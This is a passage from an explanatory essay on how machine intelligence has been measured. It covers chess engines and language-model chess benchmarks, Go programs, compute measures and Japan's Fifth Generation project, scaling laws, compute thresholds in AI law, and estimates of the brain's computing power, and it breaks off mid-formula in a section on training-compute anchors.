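According to Distillations' *Thinking Machines*, Deep Blue made an illogical sacrifice in the first game that Kasparov could explain only by human interference or something like creative thought. Murray Campbell, one of the engineers, revealed long afterwards that the move was a glitch. The program had failed to settle on a best move, so a safeguard made it play one at random. If the world champion could see ingenuity in a random move, a machine's moves are a poor guide to how it chose them.

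### Why the skill did not transfer

People play chess differently from computers. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked players to think aloud, and found that grandmasters considered better moves than weaker players did, but not many more of them. In 1973 William Chase and Simon showed players a position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it. A master could place about four times as many pieces as a beginner if the position came from a real game, but had almost no advantage if the pieces were arranged at random. Masters rely largely on a memory for meaningful patterns and the judgment to use it.

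Deep Blue made up for being weaker in the abilities behind human play by searching billions of positions, so its victory was poor evidence that machines had acquired those abilities. Distillations gives the example of finding a face in a photograph, for which Deep Blue's programmers would have had to build another machine.

A valid yardstick of general intelligence should have given higher scores to programs that were better at other tasks too. Belle's rating rose by about 1,100 points when its search depth increased from four plies to nine, but it improved only at chess. Chess programs' ratings rose over the decades with faster hardware, as well as with real advances in programming. Chess had failed this test long before 1997, so it is hard to argue that people abandoned a good measure of general intelligence only because a machine had won.

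John McCarthy, who named artificial intelligence and whose group had written the losing Stanford program, used Kronrod's comparison to criticise computer chess in *AI as Sport* (1997). He wrote that the field had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding fruit flies for racing, which would have produced some science but mainly very fast flies. McCarthy thought the need for so much computing showed how little researchers understood about intelligence. He wanted tournaments with strict limits on computation to push programmers towards better ideas.

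The historian Nathan Ensmenger argued in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (2012) that choosing chess shaped AI research, just as choosing the fruit fly had shaped what geneticists studied. Chess programs competed in tournaments, where winning counted for more than explaining anything, and the winners used deep minimax search. Researchers therefore refined that technique and paid less attention to approaches that might have taught them more about how people think. This is an early case of Goodhart's law in AI, although the winning programs really were better at chess.

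Chess did give AI useful methods, as its defenders can point out. One is iterative deepening, in which a program searches one ply deep, then two, then three, until its time runs out. It came out of chess programming, and researchers have since used it for puzzles and planning problems. Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) grant in *LLM CHESS* that some algorithms applied to chess have succeeded elsewhere, but they describe the engines themselves as unable to generalise. Shannon had hoped only for useful methods, but Newell, Shaw and Simon made a bolder claim about what a successful chess machine would itself amount to, and Deep Blue counts against that claim.

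### Go

After chess was abandoned as a yardstick, some people turned to Go, in which two players place black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. In July 1997 the journalist George Johnson wrote in the New York Times that a computer's victory over a human Go champion would be a sign that artificial intelligence was becoming as good as the real thing. The astrophysicist Piet Hut told him that such a victory might take a hundred years or more.

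Deep Blue's method fails at Go for two reasons. First, a typical Go position has about 250 legal moves, compared with 30 in chess, so looking four plies ahead gives 3.9 billion positions instead of 810,000. The second and harder problem is the evaluation function. A chess program can roughly estimate who is winning by counting pieces, but all Go stones are alike, and a stone's worth depends on whether its group will survive, which may not be settled until a hundred moves later. Nobody managed to write a good formula for estimating that worth.

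From 2006, programmers began to replace the formula for judging Go positions with a method called Monte Carlo tree search. Their programs played the game out from the current position many times with largely random moves, counted the wins, and spent more time on the moves that won more often. This brought Go programs to the level of strong amateurs.

AlphaGo, from the London company DeepMind, added neural networks, which are programs with many numerical settings that training adjusts until they give the desired outputs. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes the system. DeepMind trained a policy network on about 30 million positions from human games until it could predict a strong player's next move 57% of the time, then improved it by having it play against versions of itself. Self-play games were also used to train a second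 network, the value network, to estimate who would win from a given position. The search used the policy network to choose which moves to try, and the value network and fast simulated games to score the positions it reached. This let AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, while evaluating thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by 4–1.

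AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero needed no human games. Starting from the rules and random play, it repeatedly used search to find better moves than its network suggested, then trained the network to suggest those moves. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2018) reports that AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6 in a 1,000-game chess match against Stockfish, then the leading conventional engine. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million. Stockfish's programmers have since replaced its handwritten evaluation function with a neural network (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026, *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*).

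This answered part of McCarthy's complaint, because the machines now won with learned judgment and much less search. Shannon's arithmetic had seemed to require some kind of judgment. AlphaZero had also mastered three games with a single training method, so it would have been reasonable to expect more general ability from it than from Deep Blue.

AlphaZero's method was general, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the one that learned chess could not play Go. Training also relied on conditions that are rare outside games. AlphaZero had an exact simulator of each game and a clear result at the end of every match, and it played about 44 million games of chess against itself. Cohn calls games a closed world, in which a short tutorial can describe everything except how to play well. He also reports the game researcher Julian Togelius's point that a system designed for one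 game need not be good at games in general. This helped motivate a competition in which programs had to play ten new video games known only to the organisers.

Even at Go, machines' skill differed from people's. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*) trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a superhuman Go program trained by methods like AlphaZero's. The new program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo. It drew KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then surrounded the ring. KataGo failed to recognise the threat in time, though a good human player would have seen it. One of the researchers, Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the trick and, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo.

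AlphaZero supports the case for games as a source of methods better than Deep Blue does. In 2022 DeepMind framed the search for faster ways to multiply matrices as a single-player game and trained a version of AlphaZero, called AlphaTensor, to play it. AlphaTensor found some that mathematicians had not. The chess-playing system had learned nothing about matrices, so researchers had to transfer the technique themselves.

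### Language models at the chessboard

Chess came back as a test in 2025, for language models. The Spectator's *LLM chess* suggested that August that chess skill could be a new standardised test for chatbots. The case for this test is stronger than it was with Deep Blue, because a language model usually has no special machinery for chess and has to use the same network it uses for everything else.

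At first the models played badly. Kolasani and colleagues had each model play 30 games against an opponent that chose legal moves at random. The models could ask for the current board and a list of legal moves. Of the 44 models in the main comparison, only reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer, scored above 50%. GPT-4o drew 90% of its games, and only OpenAI's o3, on its medium setting, won every game. On its low setting, o3 also played a chess engine at several strengths, which gave it an estimated Chess.com rating of 758, slightly above the average for players on the site.

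The models lost partly because they failed to follow instructions. Models without reasoning lost 72% of their games by failing to submit a valid action and only 3% by checkmate. Kolasani's team wanted to test both chess and instruction-following, but anyone who read the results as a measure of chess alone would have underestimated some of the models.

Google's data-science platform Kaggle launched its Game Arena in the same month as the Spectator column. According to Chessdom, o3 won a knockout tournament between eight models. The models received positions as text, with no tools and nothing to check that their moves were legal. For the permanent leaderboard, Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* promised more than a hundred games between every pair of models, though the organisers' statement quoted by Chessdom mentions only "40+". An announcement in *Which AI Model Is The Best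 At Chess?* said the models were playing "not very well atm".

By February 2026, Google's own Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the leaderboard. Kelly (2026) argues in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, a post for Google, that language models rely on pattern recognition and a kind of intuition, much as people do, and their written reasoning refers to familiar ideas such as king safety. If so, chess would be a better test for them than it was for engines. But a model can write about king safety even when that isn't the reason for its move, and Google has an interest in the conclusion.

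Ratings from different tests are hard to compare. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, recorded a Game Arena rating of 1,415 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in early April and, three weeks later, a rating of 1,869 for the same model on another chess leaderboard. Elo's formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so a rating means little unless readers know who the opponents were and how the organisers fixed the scale.

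Bhaskar and colleagues tied their ratings to human ones in October 2026. They had each model play 32 games against eight engines and placed the results on the scale of the website Lichess:

| Player | Rating |
|---|---|
| Median grandmaster | 2,730 |
| Queen | 2,697 |
| Median FIDE master (two titles below grandmaster) | 2,470 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2,201 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 2,071 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 1,822 |

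The general models are now good players, though still well short of masters. The comparison probably overstates their strength, since they ran with high reasoning effort while the human ratings come from blitz, in which players have only a few minutes for the whole game. On the other hand, Gemini 3.1 Pro is no longer among the leading models. Epoch AI's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* ranks it 42nd among 248 models on an index that combines many benchmarks.

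Queen is Bhaskar's own system, a small language model connected to a neural network that already played chess at a nearly superhuman level. Its rating can't count as a language model's own achievement. At an early stage of training, a version with the chess network had a rating of 1,782 and one without it only 514. Queen also explained its moves less well than weaker players did. On the use of chess concepts it scored 2.76 out of 5, and GPT-5.6-Sol, more than 600 rating points below it, scored 3.61. (The judge was GPT-5.6-Sol itself, which may have helped.)

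Models have improved just as quickly on chess puzzles. For *Chess Puzzles* (2025), the research group Epoch AI generated 100 new positions, each with a single best move according to Stockfish. No leading model reached 40% in December 2025, but a year later the best score was 83%, on a revised version that gives broadly similar results. Five human players, most with ratings between 1,700 and 2,400, scored from 40% to 75%. Each had only about 20 puzzles, which were slightly harder than the full set. The human scores are very rough, since a player rated 2,035 tied with the one rated 2,400 and beat one rated 2,265 by 25 percentage points.

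Epoch AI says chess has little broader significance, but it keeps chess puzzles among its tests partly because they are cheap and plausibly measure some planning and spatial reasoning. Its results support the view that chess has little broader significance. Gemini 3.1 Pro and an Anthropic model released the same month are level on Epoch AI's combined index and score 76% and 79% on a software repair test, but Gemini solved 51% of the chess puzzles and the Anthropic model solved 21%.

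## Operations per second

In chess, Deep Blue's speed made up for much of the judgment it lacked. Some AI researchers had long expected speed to do the same for intelligence in general, and used computing power as a yardstick of machine intelligence.

Computer speed is measured in several units. MIPS (million instructions per second) counts elementary steps, such as adding two whole numbers or fetching one from memory. FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second) counts arithmetic operations on numbers with a fractional part, which make up most of the work in scientific computing and neural networks. LIPS (logical inferences per second) counts steps of deduction, such as concluding that Socrates is mortal because he is a man and all men are mortal. FLOP without the "/s" is a total number of operations, so a machine that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a day performs 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

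### Moravec's case for raw power

In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976), Moravec compared AI with aviation. Birds, bats and insects proved that flight was possible. Inventors with weak engines still found it extremely difficult, but "with enough power anything will fly". He believed that researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems and lacked only the machines to run them. Instead, he thought, they were spending years looking for methods that needed less computation and might not exist. Faster computers would let them try rival methods and keep whatever worked.

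Moravec estimated that the PDP-10, a computer common in AI laboratories, had about a millionth of the brain's processing power, and he thought the gap could close in ten years. In 1976 a small computer nearly as powerful as the PDP-10 cost about $1,000, so a million dollars would buy a thousand of them. Computing had been getting ten times cheaper every five years. He expected microprocessors to make it 100 times cheaper over the next five years, and then another ten times cheaper over the five after that. At that rate, a million dollars would buy the equivalent of a million small computers by 1986.

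John McCarthy's computer files at Stanford contain a reply from the same month, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), presumably by McCarthy. It grants that the shortest path to AI might well include a million-fold increase in power. But it calls the claim about known brute-force solutions "simply false", and says there is no guarantee that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the power. It also suggests a test. By Moravec's figures, a PDP-10 should need only 160,000 seconds, or about two days, to process a large picture as fully as the human visual system does. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so if he lacked only speed, he should have been able to demonstrate slow machine vision.

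This is a good objection to the claim that the solutions were known, because a slow computer with the right program still gets the right answer eventually. It is weaker against Moravec's point about experiments, because researchers seldom start with the right program, and a method that takes a day to try on one machine takes 2,700 years on one a million times slower.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

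The Japanese government made speed an official target. JIPDEC, the centre that planned the fifth-generation project, described machines for the 1990s with intelligence approaching a human's in its *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers* (1981). The machines would translate between several languages with 90% accuracy, leaving the rest to human editors, for at most 30% of the cost of human translation. They would also take dictation with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and answer questions in various professional fields.

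The planners thought such machines would have to reason from large stores of knowledge, so they set a target for the speed of reasoning. These were the figures at the time:

| Machine | Logical inferences per second |
|---|---|
| Apple II home computer | about 100 |
| Computers of the early 1980s, in JIPDEC's estimate | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| Fifth Generation target | 100 million to 1 billion |

(The Apple II figure comes from the magazine Compute! (1983), which counted one if-then rule as one inference.)

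Work began in 1982 at a new institute in Tokyo called ICOT. *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) puts the cost at about 54 billion yen over 11 years. ICOT's engineers designed special processors for logic programming, in which a programmer writes facts and rules and the computer draws conclusions from them. They then connected hundreds of these processors to work in parallel.

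The machines built by Japan's Fifth Generation project reached their target by the project's own measure, logical inferences per second. *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project*, an evaluation by Feigenbaum and Howard Shrobe (1993), gives their speed as 150 million. *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (Bibel, 1992) credits parallel processing with getting the machines to 100 million, and reports that in some cases speed rose almost in proportion to the number of processors.

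But the unit had changed. JIPDEC had reckoned that one inference took 100 to 1,000 instructions on an ordinary computer, so its target meant 10 billion to a trillion instructions per second. ICOT's description of the machines, *What is PIM?*, lists a 512-processor model at about 250 million steps of its logic language per second and equates this with 3.6 billion instructions per second, or only about 14 instructions per step. Some of the saving was real, because the processors had special instructions for this kind of work. But the test program only joined lists together, which is about as simple as a logic program gets. Tärnlund, in *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, called the machines brilliant but conceded that their LIPS "may not quite be the original LIPS".

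The machines could run large parallel programs, which few others could do in 1992. ICOT used them for tasks including proving theorems, analysing genetic data and legal reasoning. Feigenbaum and Shrobe found that these applications never got beyond demonstrations, and that the Japanese computer manufacturers became disenchanted. Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan* reproduces a June 1992 New York Times report in which the project's head, Kazuhiro Fuchi, said "we have failed to achieve such grand goals".

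Even the lead in speed was fragile. ICOT claimed in *Achievements of the FGCS Project* that its machines had the most powerful symbol processing capability in the world. Clark (1992), in another *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, wanted to see a comparison with standard processors. He pointed out that $5,000 workstations already ran Prolog, the best-known logic language, about as fast as the project's earlier single-processor machines. Stickel (1992), in *Report on ICOT*, explained that specialised chips tend to fall behind because makers of mass-market processors earn enough to keep improving their products, until these compete even on tasks they are poorly suited to.

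The project is a weaker test of Moravec's idea than it may seem. Computer specialists told the Los Angeles Times (1989) that it had veered away from AI towards parallel processing and logic programming, so ICOT never really combined great speed with a full attempt at intelligence. A supporter of Moravec could also say that the machines were far too slow. A PDP-10 executed very roughly a million instructions per second, so 3.6 billion is less than 1% of the million PDP-10s he asked for. Still, ICOT made inference at least a thousand times faster than JIPDEC's starting point, yet the translation and dictation systems that were supposed to follow never reached customers.

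### What speed leaves out

Advertised speed can mislead even about the hardware. A computer's peak speed assumes that all its arithmetic units are always busy, but in practice they often wait for data from memory or other processors. The Office of Naval Research's *ONRASIA Scientific Information Bulletin* (1993) reports that one processor of a Hitachi supercomputer, with a peak of 8 billion FLOP/s, reached at best 5.7 billion on Linpack, a standard test that solves systems of linear equations. On a small system of 100 equations, it reached only 394 million, or 5% of its peak. Another machine, from 1992, managed about a third of its theoretical speed, according to *KSR1-256*, an entry in TOP500's public ranking of supercomputers.

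Speed also doesn't measure the quality of the algorithm, and better algorithms have contributed as much as faster chips. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI looked for the least computation that later neural networks needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, which won a major image-recognition contest in 2012. By 2019 this had fallen by a factor of 44, or by half every 16 months. Moore's law, the long-running improvement in chips, would have made the same computation 11 times cheaper over that period. Multiplying the two gives a factor of about 480, but a measure of hardware alone would include only the factor of 11.

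The factor of 44 depends partly on how wasteful AlexNet's original training was. If AlexNet's creators had stopped after 62 passes through the training data, Hernandez and Brown would have calculated a factor of 30.

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls roughly threefold each year, and a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today could be matched with about 4 × 10²³ FLOP in five years.

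*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) questions whether the passage of time drives algorithmic progress. Some innovations save a larger share of the compute in larger training runs, and the compute behind notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. Suppose one innovation's saving doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. A tenfold increase takes about 20 months at that pace, so the measured saving would grow by about half each year even without further innovations. The paper attributes 88% of its estimated gains, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes that depend on scale in this way: the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and data.

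If this is right, developers of small models have gained much less from a decade of research than a threefold annual saving in compute suggests. Other data have not settled the matter. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls and how fast the capability from a given amount of compute rises, but it included too few models to check whether these gains depend on scale.

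### Scaling laws

Compute became a yardstick again in 2020, when Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They looked at training compute, the total FLOP used to train a model, rather than the speed of the machine. They found that a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of unfamiliar text, falls along a smooth curve called a power law as developers increase model size, data and compute together.

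Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind gave the best-known version in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the network's adjustable settings) and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. The estimated values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the loss added by limited model size and limited data.

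Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP. If developers divide a compute budget C in the best way between size and data, the formula becomes

L = E + k·C^(−0.15)

where k is a constant. Each tenfold increase in compute then removes about 30% of the loss above E. The improvement is dependable, but it gets steadily more expensive.

The formula also shows how compute alone can mislead. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP. Chinchilla, which Hoffmann's team built to test their formula, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. The formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. Most of that difference comes from Chinchilla's better balance between parameters and training data. With Gopher's 300 billion tokens, even unlimited parameters would have left the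 loss at 1.94, because the data term would still contribute 0.25. Chinchilla did outperform Gopher on a wide range of tests.

Such laws allow forecasts. OpenAI reported in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. No earlier yardstick in this history supported a prediction like that. Moravec's critics had asked for ideas as well as computing power. The transformer was one such idea, but once researchers had it, more computing power did bring steady improvement.

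The laws predict the loss, which is an average over all kinds of text. A small fall in the loss may come with a large gain in arithmetic or none at all. OpenAI could also forecast GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems, but said that some abilities remained hard to predict. It described one task on which models had got worse with size until GPT-4 reversed the trend. The laws' constants also hold only for a particular training method and kind of data. They don't describe what happens when developers then train a model by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, as they now do for reasoning models.

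Some forecasters use compute to predict a model's abilities as well as its loss. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) multiplies training compute by a factor for better algorithms to get "effective compute", and assumes that this determines the length of task a model can complete. It also assumes that the compute available for experiments limits the discovery of better algorithms. Under these assumptions, a slowdown in compute would reduce the growth of effective compute both directly and by slowing progress in algorithms. The paper defends the second assumption as plausible and a convenient simplification, but says it would fail if AI systems could speed up research without more computing power.

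### Compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers need a rule that a company can apply before anyone has tested its model, and they can base one on training compute. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the Commission could enforce them from August 2026. Developers can argue that a model above the threshold does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it as one that does.

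California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original training. Developers above the threshold have duties such as reporting critical safety incidents, and those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish a safety framework. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the same number for its reporting rules until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

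In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argued that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that small models often outperform larger ones. A fixed compute threshold therefore catches the wrong models, or soon will. She recommended that governments, if they use thresholds at all, adjust them over time and combine compute with other measures of risk.

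Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), but only as a first filter. Compute is easy to measure, and developers can estimate it before training starts, when there is no finished model to test. They argued that regulators should use thresholds to choose which models to examine more closely, then use evaluations of those models to decide what happens next. This approach answers the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, but it is less effective against the complaint that they miss dangerous ones, because regulators may never examine a model below the threshold.

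The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the European threshold. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming.

Algorithmic progress makes such cases more common. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. It concludes that governments would have to monitor ever smaller amounts of compute, or monitor a wide range from the start. At that rate, about two years after a model just reaches California's threshold, an equally capable model could be trained with less compute than the European threshold.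 Both laws allow for revision. The Commission can amend its threshold, and California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions each year, starting by January 2027.

Distillation, in which developers train a small model on a larger one's outputs, can be quicker still. DeepSeek fine-tuned several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with its larger R1 model, and one with 32 billion parameters beat OpenAI's o1-mini on various tests. Under the AI Act's recitals, developers should count the computation used to generate synthetic training data. But generating 800,000 answers takes a tiny fraction of the computation used to train the larger model, so the smaller one can gain much of its skill while keeping a low total.

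Developers can also use more compute when a model answers. A model uses about two FLOP per parameter for each token it writes, so one with 100 billion parameters needs 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP for a 1,000-token answer and 2 × 10¹⁶ for 100,000 tokens of reasoning. The longer answer may solve a problem that the shorter one gets wrong, yet the model's training compute is the same in both cases. Charlie Snell and colleagues found in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) that, on problems a small model could sometimes solve, extra compute when answering let it outperform a model 14 times larger. Neither law's threshold includes this compute, although one customer may use a hundred times more of it than another.

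## Estimates of the brain's computing power

Judging how close a computer is to human intelligence by its speed requires a target speed. The human brain is the only system known to do everything people can do, so forecasters tried to express its activity in operations per second. They then extended the trend in computer speed or price to find the date when it would reach that number.

Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power at least three times. In 1976, he compared the brain with the PDP-10, put its power at very roughly 10¹² instructions per second, and suggested that machines could match it by 1986. As Eliezer Yudkowsky recounts in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Moravec raised the figure to 10¹³ and moved the date to about 2010 in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. His third estimate, from 1998, is the best known.

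### The retina calculation

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs already did something similar. He reasoned as follows:

- The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each reports an edge or a movement in one patch of the image. That makes a million detections per image.
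- A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, or 10⁸ per image.
- The retina processes about ten images a second, which would take a computer 10⁹ instructions per second (1,000 MIPS).
- The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it should take 10¹⁴ instructions per second (100 million MIPS).

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue. Chess programs on ordinary computers needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue, at 200 million positions a second, was equivalent to an ordinary computer running at about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that share, and a tenth or a thousandth would have sounded about as plausible.

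Moravec expected the largest supercomputers to be powerful enough by about 2008. He doubted that anyone would use a machine costing tens of millions of dollars to do what any person can do, so he asked when the same power would cost $1,000. AI programs in 1998 ran at about 500 MIPS. Reaching 100 million MIPS from there takes 17.6 doublings, or about 26 years if speed doubles every 18 months, which gives 2024. Moravec's own answer was the 2020s.

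Many AI researchers thought human-level machine intelligence was more likely to take a few centuries, given how little the field had achieved. Moravec replied that the field had lacked the computing power to achieve more. From 1960 to 1990, laboratories bought cheaper computers instead of faster ones, so a typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS. By his conversion, even a housefly's brain was equivalent to 100 MIPS.

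The first and last steps of Moravec's method are the weakest. Joseph Carlsmith examined both in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that wanted to know when AI might match people. He pointed out that the retina not only detects edges and motion but also anticipates movement, adapts to different lighting and signals when something expected fails to appear. The step from retina to brain is also uncertain, because the brain is anywhere from a thousand to a million times larger, depending on whether one compares volume, neurons, connections or energy use. With that range, Moravec's method gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second.

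### Other ways to count

The inventor Ray Kurzweil based his estimate on the connections between neurons. He assumed that the brain has 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and that each connection performs 200 calculations a second, for a total of 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. His book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) rounded this to 10¹⁶, and its appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, forecast that $1,000 would buy that much computing power around 2023.

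His confidence came from the hardware trend. Kurzweil (2001), in *the Law of Accelerating Returns*, plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Speed per dollar had doubled every three years before 1950 and was doubling every year by 2001. He expected the growth to outlast the silicon chip, since it had already survived four changes of technology. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, the book also predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. (AI Impacts is a research group that studies AI forecasts.)

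In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford University estimated the computing power needed to simulate a brain, which depends on how detailed the simulation must be. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* (2015) lists their figures for the three levels of detail that participants in their workshop thought most plausible. A network of simplified neurons would take 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, a model of the electrical activity within each neuron 10²², and a model that includes the cells' chemistry 10²⁵. These figures are much higher than Moravec's, partly because a simulation has to copy how the brain works, whereas Moravec wanted only a program that did the same job.

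In *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015), AI Impacts tried to avoid counting operations, because nobody knows what counts as one operation in a brain. It estimated the number of signals between neurons instead, which is easier, by multiplying the number of synapses (the connections between neurons) by the average rate at which neurons fire. The result was 18 to 640 trillion signals a second. A comparable measure for supercomputers is traversed edges per second (TEPS), the rate at which they can follow links through a large random network. The best machine in 2014 reached 23 trillion TEPS, just inside the brain's estimated range. Supercomputers of the time performed roughly 500 FLOP for every link they followed. There is no particular reason to expect the brain to have the same ratio, but if it does, it performs about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

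Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods:

- **Mechanism.** The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each passes on a signal between once a second and once every ten seconds. Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He trusted this method most.
- **Function.** This is Moravec's approach of finding a program that does the job of one part of the brain, then scaling up. With neural networks that imitate the retina's output, it gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. With image classifiers in place of part of the visual cortex, it gives 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷.
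- **Physical limits.** Erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy. An ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could perform at most about 7 × 10²¹ ordinary FLOP/s.
- **Communication.** This includes AI Impacts' estimate and another that suggests 10¹⁴ or less.

He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was more likely than not enough to do what the brain does, and that there was less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10²¹. Both estimates assumed the right software, which might be very hard to create. He was not estimating the minimum computing power needed. He compared his approach to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many are enough for a bridge, although a better design might need far fewer.

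### What the spread does to a date

If hardware doubles in speed every two years, a tenfold increase takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 doublings, or about 6.6 years. Carlsmith's range for the mechanistic method, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, therefore spans about 27 years of hardware progress. The table shows how far each estimate would move a date based on Moravec's 10¹⁴.

| Estimate | Operations per second | Change in date |
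|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, bottom of mechanistic range | 10¹³ | 7 years earlier |
| Moravec | 10¹⁴ | – |
| Carlsmith, best guess | 10¹⁵ | 7 years later |
| Kurzweil | 10¹⁶ | 13 years later |
| AI Impacts, top of range | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 23 years later |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, simplified neurons | 10¹⁸ | 27 years later |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, with cell chemistry | 10²⁵ | 73 years later |

The published estimates that AI Impacts collected range from 10¹² to 10²⁸ FLOPS. If computing power doubles every two years, a tenfold error in an estimate shifts the forecast arrival of human-level AI by less than seven years, but the full range spans 106 years. That is too wide to predict whether human-level AI would arrive in a person's lifetime or their great-grandchildren's.

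### From running a brain to training one

Moravec and Kurzweil estimated the computation needed to run a program as capable as the brain. Creating such a program with neural networks also requires training, which takes far more computation. Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, accounted for training in her 2020 report on "biological anchors". She wanted to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

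Cotra began with several guesses, or anchors, for the total FLOP that training might take, and gave each a weight:

| Anchor | Training takes as much computation as... | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | one brain performs while growing up | 5% |
| Neural network, short tasks | a brain-sized network needs to learn tasks of seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Neural network, medium tasks | the same network needs for tasks of hours or days | 30% |
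| Neural network, long tasks | the same network needs for tasks of weeks to years | 15% |
| Genome | a network with one parameter per byte of the human genome needs | 10% |
| Evolution | all animals' nervous systems have performed since they first evolved | 10% |

She kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that none of these would be enough.

The lifetime anchor is the simplest conversion. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 30 years, or about 10⁹ seconds, performs 10²⁴ FLOP. At the other extreme, the evolution anchor counts the computation done by all nervous systems over evolutionary history, which is about 10⁴¹ FLOP, most of it in tiny worms.

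For the three neural-network anchors, the training compute is roughly

C = F × H × D

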